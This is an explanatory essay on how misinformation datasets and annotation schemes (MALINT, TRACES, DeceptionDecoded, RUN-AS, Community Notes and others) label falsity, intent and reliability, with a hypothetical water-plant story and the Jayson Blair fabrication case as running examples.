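| Fact-checkers' rating | Person spreading it knew it was false | Person spreading it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Below half-true | 39 | 262 |
| True or half-true | Not asked | Not asked |

Measuring how much deception a fact-check misses requires knowing how many deceptive stories were rated true or half-true. The annotators skipped all the later questions for stories with either rating, even though half-true stories are likely to contain misleading omissions. Only five stories received these ratings, far too few to represent true news.

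Asking whether the writer knew the story was false wouldn't have helped with true stories, because nobody can know that a true story is false. The reporter who made up a failed inspection, not realizing that it had really happened, believed her story was false but was mistaken. Annotators could record her dishonesty only if they were asked what she believed.

The labels are also difficult to use for studying the people who share stories. The researchers collected 471,446 tweets from 277,106 users about 186 of the stories, and report that users who spread disinformation tended to have more followers than those who spread misinformation. But the annotators judged the intention of whoever started the story, not of the users who passed it on, so a user who believed a doctored picture and reposted it still counts as having spread disinformation.

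### Separate labels for falsity and disinformation

The Bulgarian project TRACES aimed to recognise disinformation by its intent. According to the project summary published by AI4Media, a European project on artificial intelligence and the media, researchers define disinformation as intentional but then look only at whether content is fake and harmful, which the summary calls "technically wrong".

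The project's *TRACES Telegram and Twitter Dataset with Bulgarian Journalists Manual Annotations* contains 4,083 social media posts. Three journalists usually labelled each post, judging whether it was true or false and, separately, whether it was disinformation. The journalists came from different media so that the labels would reflect a range of views. The researchers asked them not to let bias affect their answers and promised them anonymity.

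Having two labels is an improvement because a journalist can mark a post as false without accusing its writer of anything. Researchers can also count the deceptive posts that a fact-check would miss because they are true. Suppose the journalists labelled 1,000 posts as false, and labelled 400 of those and another 100 true posts as disinformation. Treating every false post as disinformation would then be right 40 per cent of the time and would miss a fifth of the disinformation. The dataset's description doesn't report the real counts or how often the journalists agreed, but anyone with the labels could work them out.

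The meaning of those counts would depend on how the journalists understood "disinformation", which the project's own papers define in two ways. *New Bulgarian Resources for Studying Deception and Detecting Disinformation* (Temnikova, Gargova and colleagues, 2023) quotes the European Commission's definition, "false or misleading content that is spread with an intention to deceive", which can include true posts. *Automatic Detection of the Bulgarian Evidential Renarrative* (Temnikova, Margova and colleagues, 2025) defines it as factually incorrect information spread to deceive and cause harm. Under the second definition all disinformation is false, so a fact-check could never miss any.

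Fact-checkers did not choose these posts, so the sample probably includes more true ones than the Japanese dataset. It still isn't a sample of ordinary posts, because the researchers took it from four larger collections on topics related to deception. According to the 2025 paper, they had picked the posts in those collections using keywords about manipulation, lies and similar subjects. Many people who write about lies are accusing someone else of lying.

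Bulgarian grammar gives annotators a clue that English grammar doesn't. A verb form called the renarrative shows that a speaker is passing on something he or she did not witness, without indicating whether it is true. If a reporter used it to write that a water plant had failed its inspection, readers would know from the verb alone that she had heard this from somebody else. Temnikova and colleagues cite earlier research which found that journalists often use the form when they aren't sure their information is reliable, and that it is also common in articles that fact-checkers have flagged as misleading. The form shows only that the reporter isn't vouching for the story, which may be a sign of honest caution or a way to spread a rumour without taking responsibility for it.

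### When annotators presume malice

*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* introduces MALINT, a dataset of 1,600 English news articles from about 50 sources. Annotators judged 584 of the articles to be disinformation. For each of those, they chose from five malicious intents and could pick several or none. The intent categories come from a Polish dataset that Modzelewski and colleagues published in 2024, and MALINT's developers revised them with the help of fact-checkers.

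A student and a supervisor labelled each article separately. They agreed on about 85.31 per cent of credibility judgements but only 65.19 per cent of intent judgements. These plain percentages make agreement look better than kappa does. If both annotators used the credibility labels in roughly the final proportions, 85.31 per cent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.68. Kappa can't be estimated this way for intent, because the paper doesn't say whether annotators who chose overlapping sets of intents counted as agreeing.

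The supervisor then compared the two sets of answers, discussed differences with the student or a senior expert, and made a final choice. By the end, agreement between supervisors was above 95 per cent, which mainly shows that people can settle their differences by discussing them. The earlier figures show how hard the task was, as MALINT's developers say.

MALINT's guidelines have a more basic problem. They state that an author's intention is usually unspecified and "can only be presumed", so annotators must treat all false or manipulative information as disinformation, including falsehoods spread by mistake. But the guidelines also state that disinformation is always intentional. Annotators therefore have to look for a bad intention even behind honest mistakes.

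An annotator who reads the Harwick story in which a clerk misread the results could easily label it as disinformation meant to undermine public institutions, because the story is false and makes a public body look incompetent. The annotator could instead choose no intent, but few did. About 12.1 per cent of all 1,600 articles have one intent and around 24 per cent have two or more, which together account for nearly all of the disinformation. MALINT's labels therefore can't show how often false news is malicious, because it was nearly certain before anyone read an article that false news would be labelled that way.

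The Japanese annotators thought that 87 per cent of their stories came from people who didn't know they were false. According to MALINT's developers, a 2022 study that used an algorithm to label people who share fake news found that most of them don't do so intentionally. The developers conclude that it makes more sense to study the people behind disinformation than those who pass it on. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that everyone who writes a false article acts in bad faith.

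The list of intents also has no separate category for money, although the definition of disinformation that MALINT uses includes information spread for profit. (The guidelines mention the sale of fake remedies under anti-scientific views.) If a content farm owner in Veles invented a scandal about a government minister to earn advertising income, annotators would probably label his intent as changing political views. That label would describe the article's likely effect on readers, but he might not care how they voted.

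MALINT's developers tested how well programs could reproduce the labels. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 means a program matched the labels perfectly. The score combines the share of articles with a given label that the program found and the share of its positive answers that matched the label.

| Malicious intent | Articles | Best program | Simple word-counting program | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
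| Undermining public institutions | 321 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Undermining international organisations and alliances | 234 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Promoting social stereotypes or antagonisms | 222 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Changing political views | 197 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Promoting anti-scientific views | 154 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

When programs had to predict all five intents at once, RoBERTa Base scored highest, at 0.82. This is puzzling because that score is a weighted average over the five intents, and RoBERTa Base scored between 0.49 and 0.69 on them separately.

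The word-counting program ignores word order, so it can't follow an argument or work out why someone made it. It still scored 0.60 on anti-scientific views, probably because articles with this label share words such as "vaccine". The labels seem to depend partly on an article's topic. MALINT's definition also suggests this, since it describes malicious intent as a generalisation of narratives that recur across disinformation articles. A father who sincerely believes that vaccines harmed his child could write an article that fits such a narrative.

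In another experiment, language models analysed a text for the five intents before deciding whether it was disinformation. This raised their scores by 9 per cent on average across five English datasets, and by about 20 per cent in six other languages. Looking for these intents evidently helps models match existing labels. But the experiment never compared the models' analyses with what any writer had actually wanted, and a closer match to the labels by newer models would not show whether they can identify a writer's intention.

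### Intentions fixed in advance

Researchers can avoid guessing at intentions by making the news items themselves. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through Deception*, criticise earlier datasets for recording the intent that readers perceive, which may differ from the creator's. Their dataset, DeceptionDecoded, has 12,000 captioned pictures, and they decided the intention behind each one before producing it.

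They began with 2,000 captioned photographs from trustworthy news outlets, each with the article it came from. They prompted GPT-4o, a language model, to play a news creator and state which parts of society the creator wanted to influence and how. The model then produced captions to fit the plan, and an image generator produced altered pictures. Each original led to three new captions and three new pictures. One of each stayed faithful to the article, one had a subtle distortion, and one had a major distortion.

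One original photograph shows people laying flowers near the crash site of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in Ukraine. The subtly misleading caption describes them as "seemingly indifferent" to the site, and the other misleading caption describes them as celebrating.

Three graduate students compared each of 240 sampled items with its original and decided whether it distorted the original in a way that could mislead readers. For altered captions, kappa was 0.877 and the majority's answer matched the built-in label 99.2 per cent of the time. For altered pictures, kappa was 0.703 and the majority's answer matched the label 89.2 per cent of the time. These are good results, but the students judged whether an item was misleading, which doesn't require any view about why someone made it.

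At least one student disagreed with the others on 36 of the 240 items, and 32 of those were subtle distortions. If the sample was divided evenly among the six kinds of item, the students disagreed on 40 per cent of the subtle distortions and fewer than 3 per cent of the other items.

One disputed item began as a picture of wolves in Yellowstone National Park. The new caption said that a dangerous pack had been seen near popular hiking trails, where it threatened visitors. One side considered this misleading because the original said nothing about trails or danger. The other argued that Yellowstone is full of popular trails, so a pack of wolves there could reasonably imply some danger. Wu and colleagues attribute 33 of the 36 disagreements to this kind of ambiguity, two to faults in the generated pictures and one to a student's mistake.

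The students also checked whether misleading items fitted the creator's plan. They agreed that altered captions fitted it in 93.8 per cent of cases and altered pictures in 86.3 per cent. But they already knew the plan, and it is much easier to see that a caption about dangerous wolves fits a plan to frighten the public than to work out the plan from the caption.

DeceptionDecoded contains no examples of honest mistakes, because every distorted item came from a prompt to mislead and every faithful item came from a prompt to be faithful. A program can therefore get a perfect score for "misleading intent" by reporting any important difference between an item and the trusted article. The same program would label the Harwick reporter's story as intentionally misleading because it differs from the inspector's file, even though her clerk had misread the results.

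Even with the article for comparison, the best of the 14 models that Wu and colleagues tested averaged 86.1 per cent on captions and 69.2 per cent on pictures. Hints in the prompt strongly affected some models. GPT-4o's accuracy on misleading items fell from 71.1 to 29.3 per cent when the prompt hinted that a news item came from a reputable outlet. Better models have appeared since, but they would face the same gap in the data.

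The plans are also rather alike. Creators could aim at up to three of eight kinds of influence, and "psychological and emotional manipulation" appears in the plans for about 94 per cent of the misleading items, so that label does little to explain why one item differs from another.

### Three different questions about intention

In these datasets, "intent" can mean at least three things: knowing that a story is false, meaning to deceive readers, or having a political or social aim. Each can occur without the others.

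A satirist knowingly writes false statements without intending to deceive readers. The reporter who leaves out the late form does intend to deceive them, but writes nothing false. The man who sincerely believes that the plant has poisoned forty people isn't lying when he says so, even if he runs his website for a political aim, such as getting the mayor voted out.

| Dataset | Knowing it is false | Meaning to deceive | Political or social aim |
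|---|---|---|---|
| Murayama and colleagues | Annotators judge it | No separate question | Annotators judge the purpose |
| TRACES | No separate label | Part of "disinformation" | No label |
| MALINT | Presumed | Presumed | Annotators choose from five |
| Wu and colleagues | Follows from how they made the item | Set in advance | Set in advance |

In the Japanese dataset, annotators gave 137 stories a partisan or propaganda purpose, but thought that only 39 stories came from someone who knew they were false. Even if all 39 were among the 137, the other 98 had a political or ideological purpose and came from someone who, in the annotators' view, didn't know they were false. By the dataset's own labels, then, inferring dishonesty from a political purpose would be wrong for most of the 137 stories.

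MALINT makes that inference hard to avoid, because its annotators can record a political aim only for articles they have already labelled as disinformation. Plenty of honest journalism is also meant to change political views. For example, a newspaper that exposes a corrupt minister usually hopes readers will think less of him.

### Does agreement show that the annotators are right?

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as evidence that their labels are reliable. If two annotators give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. MALINT's annotators disagreed on 34.81 per cent of the judgements about intent, so their average error rate was at least 17 per cent.

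High agreement doesn't guarantee that annotators are right, because they can all make the same mistake. Suppose that 100 of the 301 people in the Japanese dataset knew their stories were false, but only 39 of them left an obvious sign, such as a crudely doctored picture. Three annotators who looked for obvious signs would all pick the same 39. Their kappa would be 1, but they would have missed the other 61. They would have given the same labels if only those 39 had known.

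This kind of mistake is especially likely with deception, since a competent deceiver tries to look sincere. Murayama and colleagues report that most people who spread false stories did not know the stories were false. They may be right, but the more skilful the deceivers were, the more of them the annotators would have counted as unaware.

The annotators also read the same fact-checks. If a fact-checker wrote that someone had probably misunderstood an English article, all three annotators would have had good reason to answer "probably does not know". Their agreement would then mostly reflect that fact-checker's opinion. Annotators who had read only the original posts would have had to form their own opinions, but with less information.

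The answer options can also increase agreement. The Japanese question about knowledge has no option for "impossible to tell", so annotators with no idea had to guess, and they may all have guessed that the person was honest. The question about purpose has a "no purpose / unknown" option, which was the answer for 158 of the 301 stories. If the annotators could not identify a purpose for so many stories, it is hard to believe they could tell what the person knew in every one.

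DeceptionDecoded does have a record of the right answers, and its students both agreed more and were more accurate on captions than on pictures. This is some evidence that higher agreement goes with higher accuracy when people judge whether a text is misleading. It doesn't show the same for judgements about what a writer believed. The students could compare each item with the original and see what had changed, but annotators of real news have no record of the writer's beliefs to check against.

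A fairer test would use old stories whose publishers' beliefs became known later. Annotators would read only what was public at the time, and researchers would compare their answers with the later evidence. Fox's coverage of the 2020 election would be a hard case, because Sean Hannity's testimony and Maria Bartiromo's texts suggest that he disbelieved the fraud story and she believed it. Annotators who saw only the broadcasts might well agree that both hosts were lying, or that both were sincere, and either answer would be wrong about one of them.

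## Can annotators label the text and leave intention out?

Annotators who label only what they can find in the text don't have to guess what the writer believed. They can record that an article names no sources, or that it contains a faulty argument, without accusing anyone of lying. Some researchers also hope such labels will save them from checking the facts.

### From "fake" to "unreliable"

Bonet-Jover's *Veracity vs. Reliability* describes how a team at the University of Alicante in Spain gave up veracity labels. The team thought fake news usually mixes true and false information, so it wanted a label for each part of an article. In the first version of the scheme, annotators labelled each part of 200 Spanish news items "true" or "fake" according to a published fact-check, or "unknown" if the fact-check didn't mention that part.

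This only worked for stories that somebody had already fact-checked, and many stories were too recent or too obscure for that. Fake articles also became harder to find, because websites removed them quickly and false stories moved to social media posts and WhatsApp messages. Without a fact-check, annotators had only the text, and they couldn't tell from that alone whether a claim was true.

The team therefore replaced "true" and "fake" with "reliable" and "unreliable", and called the new version RUN-AS, short for Reliable and Unreliable News Annotation Scheme. Annotators decide, without checking facts, whether the way an article is written gives readers enough reason to find it credible. Bonet-Jover presents the result as an early warning for readers who haven't yet looked at official sources.

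### How RUN-AS works

Annotators label an article at three levels.

1. **Structure.** They mark the title, subtitle, opening paragraph, body and conclusion. They also record whether the title is objective and whether it agrees with the body.
2. **Content.** They mark the phrases that say who, what, when, where, why and how, and label each one reliable or unreliable. Precise phrases count as reliable and vague ones as unreliable, so "On Friday 19 March" is better than "A long time ago", and a named research group is better than "the experts". Annotators can also note that something important is missing, such as the cause of an event.
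3. **Other signs.** They mark figures, quotations, and mistakes in spelling or formatting. They also mark "key expressions", which include insults, alarming language, personal stories and appeals to share the article.

The whole article then gets its own label. Suppose a Harwick resident posts this on a neighbourhood website:

> WARNING about our water!!!
>
> The Harwick plant failed its inspection a few days ago because a form arrived late. I saw the notice myself. Tell all your neighbours!

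An annotator would probably label it as follows.

| Words | Label | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "WARNING about our water!!!" | Title | Subjective, with poor formatting |
| "The Harwick plant" | Who | Reliable, because it names the plant |
| "failed its inspection" | What | Reliable, because it describes a specific event |
| "a few days ago" | When | Unreliable, because it gives no date |
| "because a form arrived late" | Why | Reliable, because it gives a specific cause |
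| "I saw the notice myself" | Key expression | A bad sign, because it appeals to personal experience |
| "Tell all your neighbours!" | Key expression | A bad sign, because it urges people to share |

The article as a whole would probably count as unreliable, although everything in it is true and it tells readers that the fault was only that a form was late.

The dishonest reporter could write something that looks much better: "The Harwick water plant failed its safety inspection on Tuesday 3 March, the county inspectorate reported. The plant supplies 41,000 homes." She gives a date, a source and a figure, and uses no emotional language. An annotator might rightly object that she doesn't say why the plant failed, but she could then add that it "did not meet a condition of its operating licence". That would be true and would sound precise, but readers still wouldn't learn about the form.

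### Do annotators agree about reliability?

The Alicante team tested RUN-AS on 80 Spanish articles about health and COVID-19, 51 of them reliable and 29 unreliable. (Bonet-Jover describes a larger collection, with 85 of each.) Two doctoral students with no training in the scheme first tried it on other texts totalling 1,337 words. They agreed on 80 per cent of the structure labels. They agreed more often about "who" and "what" than about "why" and "how". When they gave a phrase the same content label, they usually also agreed on whether it was reliable, except for the few "how" phrases.

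Two other annotators read the 80 articles without any of these labels and judged each one as a whole. They agreed on 75 per cent, which the team considered fairly high. But that corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.46 if both annotators used the two labels in roughly the final proportions. Evidently, two careful readers can disagree about which articles are reliable.

The team also trained programs to predict the label for the whole article. The best program that used only the text had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.948 for the best one that also used the annotators' labels for the parts. This shows that judgements about the parts fit judgements about the whole, as we would expect when annotators use the same criteria for both.

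None of this shows that the articles labeled reliable were more accurate. To find out, someone would have to fact-check a sample of each kind. If 10 of 100 articles labeled reliable were false, compared with 60 of 100 labeled unreliable, the labels would be a good way to decide what to check first. If the numbers were close, the labels would mainly measure how well the articles are written.

### Faulty arguments

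Musi and Reed (2022), in *From fallacies to semifake news*, had annotators look for fallacies, which are arguments that seem sound but aren't. Musi and Reed wanted to explain what is wrong with stories that fact-checkers place between true and false. They call these stories "semi-fake news" and assume that the writers don't intend to mislead anyone.

Naming the fallacy in a claim can be more informative than giving the claim a rating. The fact-checking site Snopes rated two claims from early in the COVID-19 pandemic "Mixture". One was that Anthony Fauci, a senior American health official, had said in February 2020 that there was "nothing to worry about". He had said that people didn't need to change their behaviour yet, but that this could change. This is a straw man, a distorted version of someone's position that is easier to attack. The other claim was that swans and dolphins were "returning"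 to Italian waterways during the lockdown. People did see the animals, but there was no evidence that the lockdown had brought them. This is a post hoc fallacy, which treats one event as the cause of another because it happened first.

The scheme has ten fallacies, including cherry picking, hasty generalisation and vagueness. Annotators answer a series of yes-or-no questions and stop at the first fallacy that fits. Musi and Reed collected 220 stories that Snopes had checked and removed those with ratings such as "true", "false" and "satire", which left 73. Two students with an hour and a half of training labelled these, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.41. An expert settled their disagreements.

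In the final version, all 73 stories contained a fallacy, but the researchers had drawn up their list of fallacies partly by studying fact-checks from the same collection, and had included "vagueness" to catch whatever the other questions missed. They didn't look for fallacies in the true stories. Musi and Reed accept that their data can't show whether fallacies are more common in misleading news than in accurate news.

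The annotators also read Snopes's comments on each story, and in some cases they could hardly have found the fallacy from the text alone. The website Gizmodo reported that a teenager with COVID-19 had died after being denied treatment because he had no health insurance. Its source was a mayor, who later withdrew the claim and said the family did have insurance. Musi and Reed discuss this as a "false cause" fallacy, though they don't think the journalists deserve much blame. But if the mayor had been right, the same headline would have contained no fallacy. The label marks a factual error, which annotators could identify only because someone had checked the facts.

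### Persuasion techniques

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has a labelling scheme designed to depend less on the facts. *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) lists 23 techniques that writers use to influence readers, including name-calling, appeals to fear, loaded language and false dilemmas, which offer two choices when there are more. Annotators mark the exact words in which each technique occurs. More than 35 people worked on about 1,000 documents in six languages. Two annotators labelled each document, and a more experienced one settled disagreements.

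Under the guidelines, annotators must not use outside knowledge or treat the task as fact-checking, since a true claim can still contain a persuasion technique. Those with experience of journalism or fact-checking still tended to check claims, and some used the "simplification" labels for articles that left out relevant information. Piskorski and colleagues considered this a mistake, because those labels are for particular patterns of argument, such as naming one cause for something that has several.

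However, several of the definitions are hard to apply without outside knowledge. Annotators can't identify a straw man unless they know what the other person really said. They can't tell that a writer has exaggerated a danger without some idea of how serious it is, or that a writer has named only one of several causes without knowing about the others. One technique, "Obfuscation, Intentional Vagueness, Confusion", even brings intention back in, because its definition requires words that are "deliberately not clear". An annotator can see that a sentence is unclear, but may not be able to tell whether the writer intended that or was just tired.

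Persuasion isn't the same as deception, either. The guidelines illustrate the "appeal to time" with Martin Luther King's 1963 speech calling for racial justice without delay. They also count an appeal to a genuine expert as a technique if the writer uses the expert's standing to support a conclusion. These labels are useful for studying how writers argue, but a program trained on them would flag a lot of honest campaigning and probably nothing in the reporter's calm account of the water plant.

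### What an article leaves out

An omission is difficult to label because the missing words are not in the text. One way to find it is to compare the article with a fuller account of the same events. In *Measuring Falseness in News Articles Based on Concealment and Overstatement*, Lee and Lee (2024) counted nouns to compare 43 false and 43 accurate Korean articles with the full story that a fact-checking website had published on each subject.

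If F is the set of nouns in the full story and A is the set in the article, their two measures are:

- concealment = the number of nouns in F but not in A, divided by the number in F
- overstatement = the number of nouns in A but not in F, divided by the number in A

In one of their examples, the full story contains the nouns "sterilisation", "disinfectant", "lung", "disease" and "prevention". The article has "disinfectant", "lung", "disease" and "causing", which is a noun in Korean. Two of the full story's five nouns are missing from the article, so concealment is 0.4. One of the article's four nouns is new, so overstatement is 0.25.

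False articles scored higher on both measures, and a simple program that used the two scores classified 92 per cent of the articles correctly. But the accurate articles contained about 63 per cent more words and other units of text than the false ones, and a longer article will usually include more of the full story's nouns. Lee and Lee also mention that many of the accurate articles were copies of the fact-checker's story, which would give them low scores on both measures automatically. (Their comparison of trends in the two groups is hard to assess, because they report the same test result as 1.425 in one place and 14.15 in another.)

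The method also treats every noun as equally important. Leaving "form" out of the article adds no more to the reporter's concealment score than leaving out the name of a pump. Because the measures ignore verbs and words like "not", an article saying the plant failed could get the same scores as one saying it didn't.

The "concealment" score only measures missing nouns, although its name sounds like an accusation. A journalist who has room for only 200 words will get a high score without hiding anything.

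Rani, Dalal and colleagues (2023) studied omission more directly in *SEPSIS*, with a dataset of what they call "lies of omission". Four of the researchers labelled 5,100 sentences as speculation, opinion, bias, distortion or "sounds factual". About half the sentences came from the *Times of India*'s Twitter account and half from a collection of fake news. For these labels, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.76, depending on the category and the source.

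Those figures are respectable, but it's unclear how they relate to omission. A writer can speculate or give an opinion without leaving anything out. The annotators labeled single sentences and had no fuller account to compare them with. One example is a headline about Hillary Clinton announcing a climate fund for women. The researchers present it as a "gray" lie, one that partly benefits the teller and partly benefits others. Nothing in the headline suggests that it is a lie or that anyone omitted anything.

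SEPSIS includes intention in another layer of labels, which records the purpose of each supposed lie, such as gaining an advantage or avoiding embarrassment. To apply these labels properly, an annotator would need to know what the writer had left out and why, but the annotators didn't even know which source a sentence came from.

The annotators never read most of the dataset. Rani and colleagues used language models to paraphrase the original sentences and replace parts of them, which turned 5,100 examples into 876,784. A mistaken label on one original sentence could therefore spread to well over a hundred others. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new sentences may not be deceptive, though they think such cases are rare.

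The labels could easily miss a real omission. The sentence "The Harwick water plant failed its safety inspection on Tuesday" would probably count as "sounds factual", and annotators assigned no colour or purpose to sentences in that category.

### The Community Notes form

Community Notes is a system on the social media platform X, formerly Twitter, in which volunteers add corrections or context to other people's posts. A volunteer who writes a note first says whether the post is potentially misleading or not misleading. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, set out the reasons that a volunteer can give for calling a post misleading:

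- it contains a factual error
- it contains an altered photograph or video
- it contains outdated information
- it misrepresents something or leaves out important context
- it presents an unverified claim as a fact
- it is a joke or satire that people might take as fact

The volunteer also has to explain the problem and cite sources from outside X.

None of these reasons depends on what the person posting believed or wanted. A volunteer can flag an article from *The Onion* because readers might take it seriously, without suggesting that its writers are liars. The form also separates factual errors from missing context, so volunteers can flag true posts that mislead. Examples would include the reporter's story about the water plant and an old report of a vaccine failure shared as if it were new.

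According to Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking organisation, volunteers also used to have to say on the form whether many or few people would believe the post and whether it could do considerable or little harm. X removed these questions in 2024. That seems a loss, because a post that few people would believe is unlikely to mislead many. Full Fact also mentions the criticism that Community Notes reduces everything to true or false. This is a little unfair as a description of the form, since only one of its six reasons is simply that the post gets a fact wrong.

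The notes that users see are only a selection of those written. Other volunteers rate each note, and X generally displays it only if people who tend to disagree with one another find it helpful. Chuai and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of notes pass this test. A note saying that a post is *not* misleading can't appear under the post, however helpful people find it.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined how this rule affects posts that people doubt. They collected 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to check. Of the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4 per cent true. Nearly 90 per cent of the posts it rated true had no note of any kind, and fewer than 2 per cent displayed a note calling them misleading. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes defending posts in the study, but X could not display any of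 them.

We can't conclude that fewer than 2 per cent of true posts are misleading, because most posts never attract a volunteer and some of those that Grok called true may have been false. Perplexity, another AI system, agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts in a sample that Wack and Warren gave it. Researchers who use displayed notes as training data should also not treat posts without a note as accurate, since a missing note usually means only that nobody wrote one.

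X also publishes the notes it doesn't display, along with the reasons their volunteer writers selected. Counting those reasons would show how often the writers object to missing context and how often to a factual error. The counts would need careful interpretation, because the people who rate a note judge whether it is helpful and may not have considered whether its writer selected the right reason.

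### A careful liar and an honest amateur

The reporter who hides the late form and the resident who shouts about it are useful test cases for these labels. The table shows how each scheme would probably classify the two cases.

| Scheme | What must the annotator know besides the text? | The reporter's story | The resident's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUN-AS | Officially nothing | Reliable, perhaps with a missing cause | Unreliable |
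| Fallacies | What a fact-checker found | Cherry picking | No fallacy |
| Persuasion techniques | Officially nothing | No technique | Loaded language or exaggeration |
| Concealment and overstatement | A full account of the inspection | Some concealment | Some concealment |
| SEPSIS | What the writer left out, and why | Sounds factual | Sounds factual |
| Community Notes | Evidence about the inspection | Misleading, because context is missing | Not misleading |

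Only the fallacy labels and the Community Notes form would get both cases right, and using either requires finding out what happened at the inspection. RUN-AS and the persuasion techniques would make the resident look worse than the reporter. To judge whether an article is misleading, annotators therefore need to know the facts but not the writer's intention.

Reliability labels are still useful. They are quicker than a fact-check, can cover stories that no fact-checker has looked at, and point to particular weaknesses that a reader or an editor can examine. "This article doesn't say why the plant failed" is a helpful comment even from someone who has never heard of Harwick. But treating the final label as a verdict is risky, because people who write badly, or in a second language, would fail more often than professional propagandists, who can learn what annotators look for.

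Bonet-Jover gives some reason to think this has already happened. The team changed its labels partly because fake news had become better at imitating real news, which made fake articles harder to collect. The imitation also makes them harder to identify with a scheme that judges articles by how they are written.

As with PolitiFact's grades, annotators using the Community Notes form would label the reporter's story the same way whether or not she had heard about the late form. But her editor could still use the note to add the missing fact that afternoon.

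## Do lies in the news read differently from honest errors?

A reporter who believes a plant failed inspection because her clerk misread the result writes the same article she would have written if it had really failed. Her purpose and her confidence in the facts are the same, so her grammar should not reveal the mistake. A reporter who writes that the plant failed when she knows it passed has a different purpose. Grieve and Woodfield argue that this difference may show in how she writes, even if she imitates her newspaper's usual style.

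Grieve and Woodfield draw their argument from research on register, the way language varies with situation and purpose. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber compared 67 grammatical features across many kinds of spoken and written English. Conversation is full of pronouns, verbs and adverbs, partly because speakers have no time to plan long phrases, while newspaper reports pack their information into nouns. If purpose and circumstances shape grammar this much, writing meant to deceive should differ at least slightly from writing meant to inform, but writing that is false by accident should not. Grieve and Woodfield therefore see no clear reason to expect true and false news to differ in style, which is a problem for anyone training a program on fact-checkers' verdicts.

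The argument is more convincing about errors than about lies. A lying reporter tries to pass for an honest one, and the better she does this, the less her style will change when she lies.

Some people who are honestly wrong may also have an unusual purpose. Baissa and colleagues, who include Grieve, later called the emphasis on deception "overly restrictive". They agree that an honest mistake need not affect style, but note that some writers of false news believe it and see their work as activism. These writers probably know that their views are unpopular and write to challenge the mainstream. The man who is convinced that the Harwick plant poisoned forty people might therefore write differently from a local reporter, although neither is lying.

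### Jayson Blair's real and fabricated articles

Jayson Blair wrote both honest and fabricated articles for *The New York Times*, so Grieve and Woodfield could look for signs of lying in one person's work. In April 2003 the paper published his article about the family of a soldier missing in Iraq. It closely resembled one that Macarena Hernandez had written for the *San Antonio Express-News* eight days earlier. Her editor complained, and Blair resigned.

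Five *Times* reporters then investigated the 73 articles Blair had published since joining the national desk in October 2002. They and their colleagues did more than 150 interviews and checked his phone logs, expense reports and emails. In one article, Blair described meeting the father of Jessica Lynch, a captured soldier, on a porch in West Virginia that overlooked tobacco fields. The house had no such view, and Blair's records suggested he had been in New York. The investigators concluded he had plagiarised or fabricated 37 of the 73 articles. He later admitted in a book that he had lied about where he had been and where he got his information.

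The other 36 articles count as real only because the investigators did not list them. Grieve and Woodfield left out articles that Blair wrote with colleagues and those under 300 words. That left 36 fabricated and 28 real articles, totaling 56,982 words.

A program measured 49 grammatical features in each article. Grieve and Woodfield compared the real and fabricated articles using Cliff's delta, which pairs every real article with every fabricated one. For each feature, delta is the share of pairs in which the real article scores higher minus the share in which the fabricated one does. The delta for word length was 0.56, so, ignoring ties, the real article had longer words in 78 per cent of pairs and the fabricated one in 22 per cent.

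| Feature | Real articles (median) | Fabricated articles (median) | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length, in letters | 4.84 | 4.68 | 0.56, higher in real |
| Abstract nouns such as "detention", per 100 words | 2.45 | 1.91 | 0.47, higher in real |
| Other nouns, per 100 words | 32.48 | 29.99 | 0.49, higher in real |
| Emphatic words such as "very", per 100 words | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.41, higher in fabricated |
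| Third-person pronouns such as "he", per 100 words | 2.88 | 3.92 | 0.27, higher in fabricated |
| Verbs such as "decide" and "propose", per 100 words | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.30, higher in real |
| "Will" and "would", per 100 words | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.22, higher in real |

Grieve and Woodfield conclude, first, that the fabricated articles were less dense in information. In a fabricated article about a soldier and a computer, Blair wrote, "It broke, and he fixed it by pulling out the fuse". In denser prose, this might have been a single noun phrase, leaving the rest of the sentence for more information. A sentence in a real article about the Washington sniper case begins, "The detention hearings bring the Justice Department one step closer", which has far more nouns and no pronouns.

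Grieve and Woodfield also conclude that Blair wrote his fabrications with less conviction. He hedged more in the fabricated articles than in the real ones, and less often said what officials would decide or who had done what. He never met Lynch's father, for example, but wrote of him, "It was almost as if he wanted to talk about anything". He also used "says" 56 times in the fabricated articles and only once in the real ones, where he nearly always wrote "said". They think the present tense can suggest doubt, as "he says he will come" sometimes does.

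The evidence about density is better than the evidence about conviction. All 13 of Blair's articles on the Iraq war's effects at home were fabricated, while most of his real articles covered the sniper case. Some differences could therefore come from the type of story, since stories about anxious families naturally contain more pronouns and honest feature writers often use "says". Grieve and Woodfield checked for this by comparing only the sniper articles, 25 real and 20 fabricated. Of the 28 features that had differed noticeably across the whole collection, 14 still did, including word length and the use of nouns.

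Even 28 out of 49 is less impressive than it sounds, because any delta above 0.147 counted as a noticeable difference. In a random split of 64 similar articles into groups of 28 and 36, about 15 of the 49 features would be expected to pass that threshold. Grieve and Woodfield did not test for chance, since they only wanted to describe these articles. The differences in word length and nouns are much too large to be luck, but the difference in "will" and "would" could easily be.

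Blair wrote both the real and the fabricated articles for the same newspaper in the same six months, so the results can't come from comparing professionals with amateurs. But they don't show that other liars write as he did, or even that lying caused the change in his style. Grieve and Woodfield suggest that he wrote less densely because he was in a hurry and had little real information. An honest reporter who was short of time and information might do the same. The Harwick reporter who left out the late form had all the facts in front of her, so her article could be as dense as any other.

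The fabricated group is also mixed. It includes plagiarised work, some of which other reporters had written honestly.

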